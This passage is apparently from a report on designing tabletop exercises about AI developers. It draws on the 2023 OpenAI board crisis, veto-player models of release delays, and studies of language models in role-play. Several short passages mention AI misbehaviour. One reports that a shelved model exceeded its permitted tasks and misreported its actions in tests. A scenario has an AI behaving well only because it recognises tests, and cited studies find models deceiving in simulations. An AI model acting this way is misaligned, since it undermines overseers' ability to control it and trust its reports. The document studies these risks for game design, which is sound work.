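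A shorter game is a better way to save time. The Panalba boards needed only 45 minutes, and Armstrong's four versions used 214 groups, many of them from ordinary management courses. In that format, 72 AI games would take 54 hours of play and 288 players. Recruiting that many is possible, since Stark and Milyavsky studied 468 students from twelve American law schools, randomly assigned to opposing sides of an injury case. Students are not AI executives, and 45 minutes can't reproduce the pressure that builds up over an afternoon of racing a competitor. The organisers could use short games to find out whether the split has any effect, then run a few full-length ones to see whether the effect persists under that pressure.

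## What the CEO, board, safety staff and employees of a real developer can do

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Before he returned, almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. When he returned, three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. An exercise that splits a developer into roles should give players the powers these people used, so that similar events are possible, though they needn't happen in every game.

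Much of the inside account of Altman's firing came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who claimed that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Several people involved in the firing testified at the trial in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman. Some witnesses also had a lot of money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist who helped remove Altman, owned a share of OpenAI worth about $5 billion in November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

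### How the directors got a majority

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, company president Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the independent directors had four votes, which was a majority of the six-member board but would have been one short on the nine-member board.

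In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other. He used a disappearing email and didn't include Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

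Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review. He had suggested people for the directors to interview but didn't know whether the interviews took place.

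The directors had few other ways to find out what the company was doing. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media former director testifies*, Toner testified that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. She gave no single cause for the firing. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Bendor and Hammond's argument about well-informed subordinates fits this case, with the chief executive as the subordinate, because the board could dismiss Altman but relied on him and his executives for the information that would justify doing so.

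### From the firing to the return

On Friday 17 November, the four directors voted unanimously to fire Altman (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership*, 2026). They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive. Altman learned of the decision only minutes before it took effect. The directors had not heard his side or Brockman's and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor, according to Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge.

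The secrecy kept Altman from organising against the vote, but it also meant nobody had told the directors how others would react. Altman testified that he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late (Lopatto, 2026). Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. He couldn't get clear reasons from the directors afterwards, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

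Microsoft could employ the whole company, a power that nobody inside OpenAI had, and by Saturday it was preparing to use it. Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, The American Bazaar reports. Meanwhile, the directors were considering a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, who dates the talks to Saturday or Sunday, was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

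On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati wanted to rehire both. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, in their second change of chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its own new AI group.

On Monday 20 November, the staff published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and bring the two men back. Eventually, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it. Early reports gave lower numbers because people were still signing; *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, by Vance, Ludlow and Savov, reported about 600. The signatories wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit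 unless the board leaves*. Their threat was more credible because Microsoft had already offered the jobs.

The employees and the directors each lacked information that the other side had. Sutskever had shown the finished memo to nobody else at OpenAI before he sent it, except perhaps Murati, so most employees who signed the letter probably judged the board without seeing its main evidence. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He signed the letter three days after voting to fire Altman, because he feared that the instability would destroy the company.

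The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. The outgoing directors won two concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

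### Which exercises could produce this outcome

When one team plays the whole company, it can announce a new chief executive, but no player loses a job and nobody has a reason to fight the decision. The facilitator can narrate a boardroom coup or a staff revolt, but the players are then responding to a crisis they didn't cause. The table compares three casts.

| Step in 2023 | One company seat | CEO, board, safety and employee seats | The same four seats and a partner |
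|---|---|---|---|
| Directors fire an unwilling CEO | Only if the facilitator narrates it | Yes | Yes |
| Staff threaten to resign together | Only if the facilitator narrates it | Yes | Yes |
| A partner offers the staff jobs | Another team may recruit them | Only if the facilitator makes the offer | Yes |
| A director changes sides | No | Only if directors can vote separately | Only if directors can vote separately |
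| The CEO returns and most directors leave | Only if the facilitator narrates it | Possible, but the board may outwait the staff | Yes |

Four roles do not fully cover even the events inside the company. Sutskever was chief scientist, a director and one of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI. He could therefore collect evidence from executives, vote on it and later switch to the staff's side. When a game assigns the board and the safety team to different players, neither player can do all three.

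An exercise without a partner company would probably also fail to reproduce how the OpenAI crisis ended. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, built supercomputers for OpenAI and held a licence to use its technology. It could give the staff jobs, computers and existing models to build on, while a start-up founded by Altman would have had to find most of these first. Without Microsoft's job offer, each employee who left would have risked losing a salary and shares for an uncertain future, and the board might have waited for the threat of resignations to fade.

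One case can't establish this for certain. Several people resigned before Microsoft announced anything, and other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Employees had a financial motive, because the firing endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner later claimed that many feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. It's also unclear how many of the people who signed the letter would have left.

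Microsoft's formal rights mattered less than these resources. According to Piedmont Exedra, its contracts let it take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold OpenAI's technology. Yet the directors fired Altman without calling Nadella, whose influence began afterwards.

The threat also worked only on people who wanted OpenAI to survive. When executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would betray its mission, Toner replied that letting it collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but definitely not in these. At the trial, former employee Campbell testified that large amounts of computing power were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever disagreed about what progress required, testifying that without funding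 there would be no big computer. A board player will probably give in to a mass resignation if the role sheet makes the company's survival a goal, but may not if the only goal is safe AI.

### OpenAI's board after the restructuring

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* reports that the nonprofit kept its oversight. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, even though it held only 22.5% of the shares in 2026. Microsoft held 23.3%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

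The Foundation has formal authority over the company, but their boards are made up of mostly the same people. As of May 2026, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them were also directors of the company, according to Courthouse News. If the Foundation's board objected to a decision by the company's board, those seven would be objecting to their own decision. A simple majority would take five votes, and Altman's opponents could no longer count on having them, since only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who fired him.

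The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. Under the restructuring terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, this committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. This is the clearest formal safety veto at OpenAI, and a group of directors holds it. A safety lead at OpenAI who wanted to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes would have to persuade the committee, whereas the safety lead in the release case could refuse to sign.

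Microsoft would probably be better prepared for another crisis. It won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees, which would be about 450 people at OpenAI's current staff of about 4,500. They might hear of a boardroom dispute before it ended. Microsoft's rights now also cover technology that OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence, which its first contracts excluded.

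OpenAI's employees would find it harder to repeat their 2023 letter. Getting 97% of staff to sign again would take about 4,350 signatures, and the company has no recognised trade union to collect them.

### Anthropic's trust, whistleblowers and open letters

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023, is a small group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the number rises over time to a majority. The trustees don't run the company or approve its models, so to stop a release they would have to elect directors who opposed it, and those directors would have to overrule or replace the chief executive.

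This makes the Trust slow. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change its powers without the trustees' consent. No open conflict has yet shown whether the trustees would use their power against Anthropic's management, or whether staff and investors would accept the result. OpenAI's directors also had an undisputed right to dismiss their chief executive, but the dismissal lasted only five days.

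California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff at advanced AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly inform their officers and directors of the reports.

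In the release case, the safety lead would have to decide whether the unexplained bad test result amounts to a catastrophic risk before she could rely on the law. An ordinary engineer with the same result might not qualify, although California also protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking. Neither rule gives the same protection to someone who gives the test result to a newspaper. None of these laws lets an employee stop a release, but a report can bring in an official who may stop it.

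In May 2024 it emerged that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Before that, a safety researcher who resigned in protest might have had to choose between explaining why and keeping most of her wealth.

Anyone can still publish an open letter. Employees published one, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and in September Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The timing doesn't show that the letter persuaded either man, since both had other reasons, including incidents with their companies' own models that summer. Employees could publish the letter, but the executives decided how to respond. The 2023 letter had more force because its signatories in effect named a deadline and an employer that would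 hire them.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in internal tests the model went beyond its permitted tasks and didn't always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also less likely than its predecessor to give up when it met an obstacle, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

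The public accounts don't identify who made the decision. Jain explained it but may not have made it. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's story in Greek, attributes it only to the company. The safety staff may have blocked the release, Altman may have accepted their advice, or Kolter's committee may have required a halt. Any of these would have led to the same announcement, but each implies different powers for a safety lead in an exercise.

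Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 "seemingly unilateral" and argues that no private company should make it. He notes that the decision had a commercial cost, since OpenAI announced it a day before its conference for software developers and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

OpenAI shelved a model, which no team in the 43 documented games of Intelligence Rising did with the final technology. But waiting did not mean losing the race for OpenAI, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and plans to build later versions on the same base model as the shelved one. A single company team could also have made this decision without internal opposition, so the case supports making delay a realistic option in an exercise, but it is not evidence for splitting the developer.

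### What a role sheet can take from this record

The best public evidence is about the chief executive and the board, but most of it comes from one crisis, and the participants disagree about it. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports. A designer who writes the chief executive as a liar takes a side in that dispute. It would be safer to give the player information that the board lacks and let her choose what to share.

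In the best-documented case of employees using their power, they backed the chief executive against directors who thought he was resisting oversight. So a designer who writes the employee representative as a natural ally of the safety lead is guessing. It is also unclear how many of OpenAI's staff would threaten to leave over a dangerous release if no partner had promised them jobs.

There is too little evidence about safety staff to write a reliable role sheet. Sutskever acted mostly through his board seat, and there is no public record of the Superalignment team acting as a group during the crisis. OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after he left in May 2024. The Astra decision shows that safety tests can matter, but not whether the people who run them can insist that the company act on the results. Designers have to choose how much authority to give the safety lead, and should tell players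 that they made this choice. The table lists what the record supports for each group, mostly from OpenAI.

| Group | Formal power | Informal power | Information | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Runs the company, assigns staff and computers, and has a vote on OpenAI's board | Loyalty of staff and investors, and offers from other employers | Knows the plans and can decide what the board hears | The board can dismiss the CEO, and executives can pass evidence to directors |
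| Board | Appoints and dismisses the CEO; a committee of OpenAI's Foundation can halt a release | Can seek a merger or bargain over its own departure | Depends largely on management and on executives who confide in it | Needs a majority, a staff willing to stay and a partner willing to keep supplying computers |
| Safety staff | Test models and report dangers, with legal protection for some reports; no veto is publicly documented | Expertise, access to directors and resignation in protest | See bad test results early, but may not know what the CEO has promised investors | Management can disband the team, and the law protects only certain reports |
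| Employees | Can resign and report suspected lawbreaking | Open letters and mass resignation | Know their own work, but in 2023 most probably hadn't seen the board's evidence | Must act together, may lose shares and need somewhere to go |

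## Choosing seats, powers and rules: a twelve-player example

Suppose an organiser has twelve players, one facilitator and 30-minute rounds, and wants to play the release case from the start of the report as part of a wider race between companies and governments. She could design the exercise in two ways. Version A has six seats with two players each: the leading developer, a rival developer, the United States, China, the AI, and outside safety groups. Version B replaces the leading developer's seat with a CEO, a board, a safety lead and an employee representative, which makes nine seats. Everything else stays the same.

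### What three more seats cost

If each company seat has one player, the leading developer needs four people instead of two, so two must come from other seats. The organiser could take one from the rival developer and one from the outside safety groups, which leaves pairs playing the United States, China and the AI. The rival's remaining player then has no partner to check plans with or to write the orders during negotiations. A slower rival also makes waiting less risky for the leading developer.

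| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 6 | 9 |
| Players at the leading developer | 2 | 4 |
| Players everywhere else | 10 | 8 |
| Possible pairs of negotiating seats | 15 | 36 |
| Facilitator's time per seat | 5 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Facilitator's time for the leading developer | 5 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
| Facilitator's time for everyone else | 25 minutes | 16.7 minutes |

With *n* seats, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of seats. Suppose each pair is to have one five-minute conversation. In version A, the two players in each seat can attend different meetings, so all the conversations can finish in 15 minutes. In version B, the CEO would need eight conversations, which would take 40 minutes, longer than the round.

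Only six of the 21 extra pairs are inside the company. The other 15 connect the board, the safety lead and the employees to outsiders such as China or the rival. If only the CEO may deal with outsiders, the total falls to 21 pairs, but then the safety lead can't warn the US government. The organiser could instead allow a few other contacts that matter to the story, such as the safety lead with the US government and the employees with the outside safety groups.

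The facilitator's time is harder to save. Giving each of the nine seats five minutes would take 45 minutes a round, so a three-hour session would have four rounds instead of six. A second facilitator would help, but the two might rule differently on similar actions.

### How the decision rule can settle the result

In version B, the organiser also has to choose how the company makes decisions. Suppose it must decide how many months to delay the release. The CEO wants 1 month, the board 4 and the safety lead 9, and each prefers a delay closer to her own number. The employee representative has no vote.

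If the CEO decides alone, the delay is 1 month. If the CEO, the board and the safety lead vote by majority and anyone can propose an alternative, the delay is 4 months. The board and the safety lead both prefer 4 months to 1, the CEO and the board both prefer 4 to 9, and no other delay can win a majority against 4.

If all three must agree, the result depends on what happens when they don't. Suppose the company releases the model immediately unless everyone agrees to a delay. The CEO wants a one-month delay, so she will accept up to 2 months, which is no further from her preference than immediate release. The board would accept up to 8 months and the safety lead up to 18, but the CEO can block any delay longer than 2 months.

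Suppose instead that the company starts with a 12-month hold and everyone must agree to shorten it. The safety lead wants 9 months, three fewer than the default, so she accepts anything down to 6. The CEO and the board would accept a much shorter hold, but they need her agreement, so the delay is at least 6 months. In general, a player who wants *i* months and faces a default of *d* accepts anything between *d* and 2*i* − *d*. The players' preferences are the same in both cases, but every possible delay in the second is at least three times as long as the longest in the first.

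The right to make proposals also matters. The next table gives the delay in months when only one player can make an offer and the others must accept or reject it, assuming that players accept when they are indifferent.

| Rule | Default is immediate release | Default is a 12-month hold |
|---|---|---|
| CEO decides alone | 1 | 1 |
| Majority, anyone can propose | 4 | 4 |
| Majority, only the CEO can propose | 1 | 1 |
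| Majority, only the safety lead can propose | 8 | 9 |
| Unanimity, only the CEO can propose | 1 | 6 |
| Unanimity, only the safety lead can propose | 2 | 9 |

The same three people can therefore delay the release by 1 to 9 months, depending on the rule the organiser chooses. If she reports that "the company waited nine months" without giving the rule, readers can't tell that the delay mostly reflects her choice.

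The calculation comes from a standard way of comparing governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argued that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each one is more united internally. Tsebelis (2000) gave the European Union as an example in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. For years, every government in its Council of Ministers had in effect held a veto. After a 1987 act brought in qualified majority voting, the governments passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. They also wanted a single market, so the voting rule was probably not the only cause.

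Tsebelis also showed that some vetoes have no effect. The board's preferred delay of 4 months lies between the CEO's 1 and the safety lead's 9, so the board also prefers any delay that both of them prefer to the default. In his terms, the other two have "absorbed" the board, and its veto doesn't change which delays are possible. To influence the outcome, the board's player needs a majority vote, the right to make proposals or the power to dismiss the CEO. The veto would matter more if the board's preference fell outside the range from 1 to 9 months. A board that wanted no delay, as impatient investors might, would block even the 2 months that the CEO would accept.

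A safety veto also makes the company more cautious only if the default is cautious. Tsebelis points out that whether someone should want stability depends on whether they like the status quo. A safety lead can use her veto to keep a 12-month hold in place, but she can't use it to stop an immediate release that happens by default. Designers who want a cautious company might do better to change the default than to add another veto.

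The model assumes that delay is the only issue, that everyone knows what the others want, and that nobody changes her mind, bluffs or leaves. It also treats a month too many and a month too few as equally bad. If the CEO minded a month too many twice as much, she would accept at most 1.5 months under the immediate-release default, not 2. In play, she could also replace the safety lead, or offer her a larger team in return for a shorter hold. These simplifications are good reasons to play the game instead of just calculating the answer, but the organiser should calculate it first so that she can recognise results that her rules made likely.

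### What the safety lead knows and who can leak it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the gap between what AI companies know and what governments and the public know as a main lesson of Intelligence Rising. In version A, the whole gap lies between seats, because both players at the leading developer read everything. In version B, part of it moves inside the company, where a warning can get lost at any step between the AI's player and the board. The AI's player knows whether the model behaved well in testing only because it recognised the tests. The safety lead has one bad result but doesn't know the cause, the CEO has heard that testing went "mostly fine", and the board has the CEO's summary.

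A secret does not automatically create a conflict. Suppose the CEO wants a 1-month delay only because she hasn't seen the bad result, and would want 5 months if she had. If the CEO decides alone, the safety lead gains four months by telling her about the result. A veto would gain the safety lead at most one month if the default were immediate release. A sensible safety lead will therefore tell the CEO in the first round.

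The secret will last only if the safety lead has a believable reason to delay telling the CEO. Perhaps she raised a false alarm last year, or she thinks the test may be faulty and wants another month to check it. The CEO may also have hinted at merging the safety team into the product team. Instructing the safety lead not to tell the CEO would keep the secret just as well, but the organiser would then have made her most important decision for her.

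The organiser also has to decide what counts as proof. If players can only talk, the CEO can say that the safety lead is mistaken and nobody can check. Letting the safety lead show a card with the test result would end the argument. A real test report usually provides some evidence but can still be disputed, so the organiser could add a second card on which an engineer argues that the test was badly designed. The safety lead must then choose whether to show one card or both.

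Leaks need limits too. Everyone with a secret will leak it early if leaking carries no risk, and perhaps nobody will if it always leads to dismissal. Under one workable rule, the safety lead and the employee representative may each send one document per round to one outside seat. The facilitator rolls a die, and on a 1, 2 or 3 the CEO learns who sent it. She can then fire the leaker, whose player joins the outside safety groups or the rival instead of sitting out the rest of the game. Moving the player also replaces one of those the outside seats lost in version B. The employee representative should know less than the safety lead, or both will leak the same thing. For example, the representative might know that testers worked through the weekend but not what they found.

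### Keeping every seat busy

A player can have a named role, a secret and a veto and still have nothing to do in most rounds. This happened to the additional teams in early versions of Intelligence Rising and to the public in The Endgame. The organiser can check for this problem before the game by writing down, for each seat, one action that the player can take in an ordinary round without permission and that would matter to at least one other player.

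The CEO passes easily because she assigns the company's money and computers. The safety lead might choose which of two tests to run, since there is time for only one. The employee representative could control some staff time. If the company has ten units each round, she might be able to move two off a project for one round, which slows it without a formal strike. The board is the hardest to fit in. Letting it question one executive per round would give it something to do and make it less dependent on the CEO for information.

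Too many actions can also distort play. Games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action, according to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks. A board player who gets a new power every round may feel she ought to use it, and could try to dismiss the CEO three times in a game that covers one year. The organiser can reduce this pressure by letting players save an unused action for later. If the board still has little to do, it probably shouldn't have a full-time player.

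### Does the exercise only find the conflict in its role sheets?

A serious objection to version B is that the organiser created the conflict by writing that the safety lead wants 9 months and the CEO wants 1. An argument between them may look like evidence that safety staff and executives clash over releases, but it only reflects the roles they were given. Contrary Research does something similar between companies. It tells the players of the safety-focused developer that they believe alignment must keep pace with capabilities, and gives the leading developer's players investors who demand revenue, so an argument between the two teams about safety is unsurprising.

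One reply is to vary the sheets and see which results change. In the delay model, when the default is immediate release and all three must agree, the delay is at most 2 months whether the safety lead wants 9 months, 5 or 2. That limit comes from the CEO's position and the rule, so a mistake in her sheet would not affect it. With the 12-month hold, the result depends heavily on her sheet. If she wants 7 months, the minimum delay falls from 6 months to 2, and if she wants 5, there is no minimum.

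Players could also set their own goals. The sheet would describe the safety lead's job, powers and information but not the delay she wants. Before the first meeting, each player would privately write down a number for the delay they want. The sheet would then no longer create the conflict, but the players still could, as Armstrong's profit-minded Panalba boards showed. Running the game with several groups, as the War on the Rocks article recommends, would show how much the outcome depends on who is playing.

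Organisers should at least publish the sheets, the default and the decision rule with the results. Readers can judge a modest claim such as "With immediate release as the default and a veto for every officer, the company waited two months or less in all six games." Six games are far too few to support the general claim that safety leads cannot delay a release.

Even with these replies, an exercise can't show how often real CEOs and safety leads disagree. It can show what people do once they disagree, if the sheets leave that open. For example, if safety leads in several groups take their test result to the US government without trying the board first, the organiser has learned something she didn't write into the sheets.

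### A smaller split, dice and a board that meets on demand

The least disruptive way to split the leading developer is to make one of its two players in version A the CEO and the other the safety lead. There are then seven seats, 21 possible pairs and 4.3 minutes of the facilitator's time for each seat, and no other team loses a player. At least one run of the AI 2027 exercise may have done this. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, has a role for a leading AI company "(its leadership and its safety team)", which could mean two seats or two jobs on one team. Players' accounts of other runs don't mention a company safety team.

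An internal check can stand in for the employees. Whenever the CEO releases a model over the safety lead's written objection, the facilitator rolls a die, and on a 1 or 2 enough researchers resign to delay the next model by three months. The roll takes a few seconds, but the CEO may simply plan around the average delay of one month. With nobody playing the researchers, she can't ask what would persuade them to stay, and they can't organise a letter. The check therefore works best when the exercise needs employees as a constraint on the CEO but isn't about how they behave.

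The board could meet only in response to a trigger, such as a written objection, a leak or a request for more money. A co-facilitator or an observer could play the chair for ten minutes, so that no other team loses a player for the whole session. Borrowing someone from the rival would be a mistake, since she would learn company secrets and might vote to damage the company. The choice of trigger matters as much as the vote, because if only the safety lead can call a meeting, a CEO who keeps her satisfied or hides bad news from her never has to face the board. That may be realistic, but it is again the organiser's decision. A chair who arrives in the third round has to rely on whoever briefs her, so the CEO and the safety lead should each get two minutes with her.

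The seven-seat game includes all four internal groups, but a die stands in for the employees and the board takes part only occasionally, so only the CEO and the safety team can surprise the organiser in an ordinary round.

### Language models in the minor roles

A language model could also play the board chair or the employee representative, so those seats would need few if any human players. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works on AI in wargames and sorts the games by how freely players can act and adjudicators can rule. An exercise about an AI developer belongs with the games that give both wide freedom. These are the hardest to automate, and few people had tried before language models became capable. The review describes early tests in which models reasoned poorly, made things up and broke the rules.

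As with the online version planned for the AI 2027 exercise, the main worry is that a model will give in too easily. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes negotiating models that concede too early. One possible cause is training on human ratings, a common method, because raters tend to favour agreeable answers. In the example with a 12-month hold, a safety lead who understands her position never accepts less than 6 months. If a model in her seat settles for 3 because the CEO sounds reasonable, the delay is only half her minimum.

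The organiser could program the seat to reject anything below 6 months. The model would then keep to that limit only because the organiser had set it, so the seat would in effect be an internal check that can also hold a conversation.

Models don't always behave so agreeably. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three advanced models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and found sophisticated strategic behaviour. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) notes that this included deception, with leaders signalling one thing and doing another. But a model may play an enemy head of state more stubbornly than a colleague who wants the company to succeed, so Payne's result doesn't show how it would play a safety lead. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

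Solopova and colleagues compared six models directly with groups of MBA students, giving both the same briefings and options in four simulations. Three were international crises, and one was a wildfire in which the actors included Amazon and a joint Google and Microsoft team. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. The second-round agreement was about what random picks would have produced, since each choice had three to six options and chance agreement was therefore about 17% to 33%.

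This doesn't prove that the models played differently from people in general, since a second group of students might also have chosen differently from the first. Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation, which called for cooperation, and a company arguing over a release is probably closer to the competitive cases. The models justified their choices mostly by citing stability and coordination, with little adversarial reasoning, even though they chose harsher actions in the second round. A model playing the board chair might likewise fire the CEO and describe the decision as a way to improve teamwork.

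A longer role sheet may not help much. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation with the real answers was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Accuracy was 74.8% with the full set of answers, 74.6% with only basic facts such as age, income and politics, and 73.4% with no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%. The researchers also found distortions in the predictions, including stereotyping and too much rationality.

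An exercise needs only a believable safety lead, not a copy of a particular one, so the task is easier than the one Peng and colleagues set. But their result suggests that two pages of biography may still produce the model's general idea of a safety lead. Different seats may also end up sounding alike. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) describe a tool for wargames with language models, which some of them built, in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*. In an early test with a small model, they were surprised by how similarly their personalised characters behaved. The small model also drifted towards diplomacy when that didn't suit its character. Larger models often stayed in character better.

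One model should not write every part. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by three older OpenAI models. A single model wrote the whole discussion among a team's six members, and the researchers describe the result as a "farcical harmony". Making the players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect on the team's decisions. The newer models weren't closer to the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4o did so for 9. If the same model writes the CEO, the board and the safety lead in one conversation, they may not act like separate players.

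There is also some evidence that an AI model can represent groups inside an organisation without a separate seat for each. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame by NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, people from NATO countries played against a Russian team run by AI. The designers assigned weights to Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and its limits on escalation, and the model had to balance these each turn. NSI reports that the model kept up effective opposition and put pressure on the human players. An organiser could run the rival developer in the same way, with weights for its board, safety team and staff. This would free a player for version B, although the organiser would have to guess the weights. In an earlier NSI exercise, *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the AI team played more defensively than the human one and made recommendations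 on nearly everything, while the people concentrated on a few large decisions. An AI playing the safety lead might similarly raise many concerns without threatening to resign over any of them.

Stephen Worman and Rooney (2025), who work on gaming at the research organisation RAND, think AI can be useful where people can check its results by other means. They warn that using it to impersonate a decision-maker risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". A reply to Payne in War on the Rocks (2026) goes further, calling it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by models as wargaming, because wargames study how people think. That objection is weaker when a person plays the CEO and a model plays the employee representative, because the organiser can still observe how a person makes the CEO's decisions, but it applies in full to any conclusion about how employees behave.

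It is therefore safer to give a model jobs where its firmness doesn't matter. It could answer the safety lead's technical questions, write the newspaper's story after a leak, or draft the facilitator's rulings for her to correct. At the US Army War College, a few seminars in the 2026 academic year tried a simple tabletop exercise in which language models sped up adjudication, according to War Room (2026). If a model cut the time the facilitator spends on each ruling by a third, she could handle nine seats in the 30 minutes that six take now, and people could play all nine.

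### Which design suits which purpose

For teaching, the seven-seat version is usually enough. The CEO and the safety lead can have a real argument, nobody else loses a partner, and students have few extra rules to learn. War Room warns that rules can crowd out the learning in teaching games, a particular danger with nine seats, three kinds of vote and a procedure for leaks. A scripted conflict is acceptable here if the teacher reveals the script in the debrief. She could replay the final decision with the default reversed, so that students see the delay change while their own goals stay the same. Language models can fill empty seats in practice sessions, much as they play alongside students in *AgentBnB* (2025), a browser version of a cybersecurity tabletop exercise.

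To explore what might happen inside a company, the organiser should keep all four company seats and drop some of the outside ones. If the only seats are the CEO, board, safety lead, employees, rival and US government, each can again have two players. There are again 15 pairs of seats and five minutes per seat, and the facilitator announces what China, the AI and the outside groups do. The players should set their own goals, and people should play every seat, because the organiser wants to see moves she didn't expect. Version A is better for exploring how companies and governments race each other.

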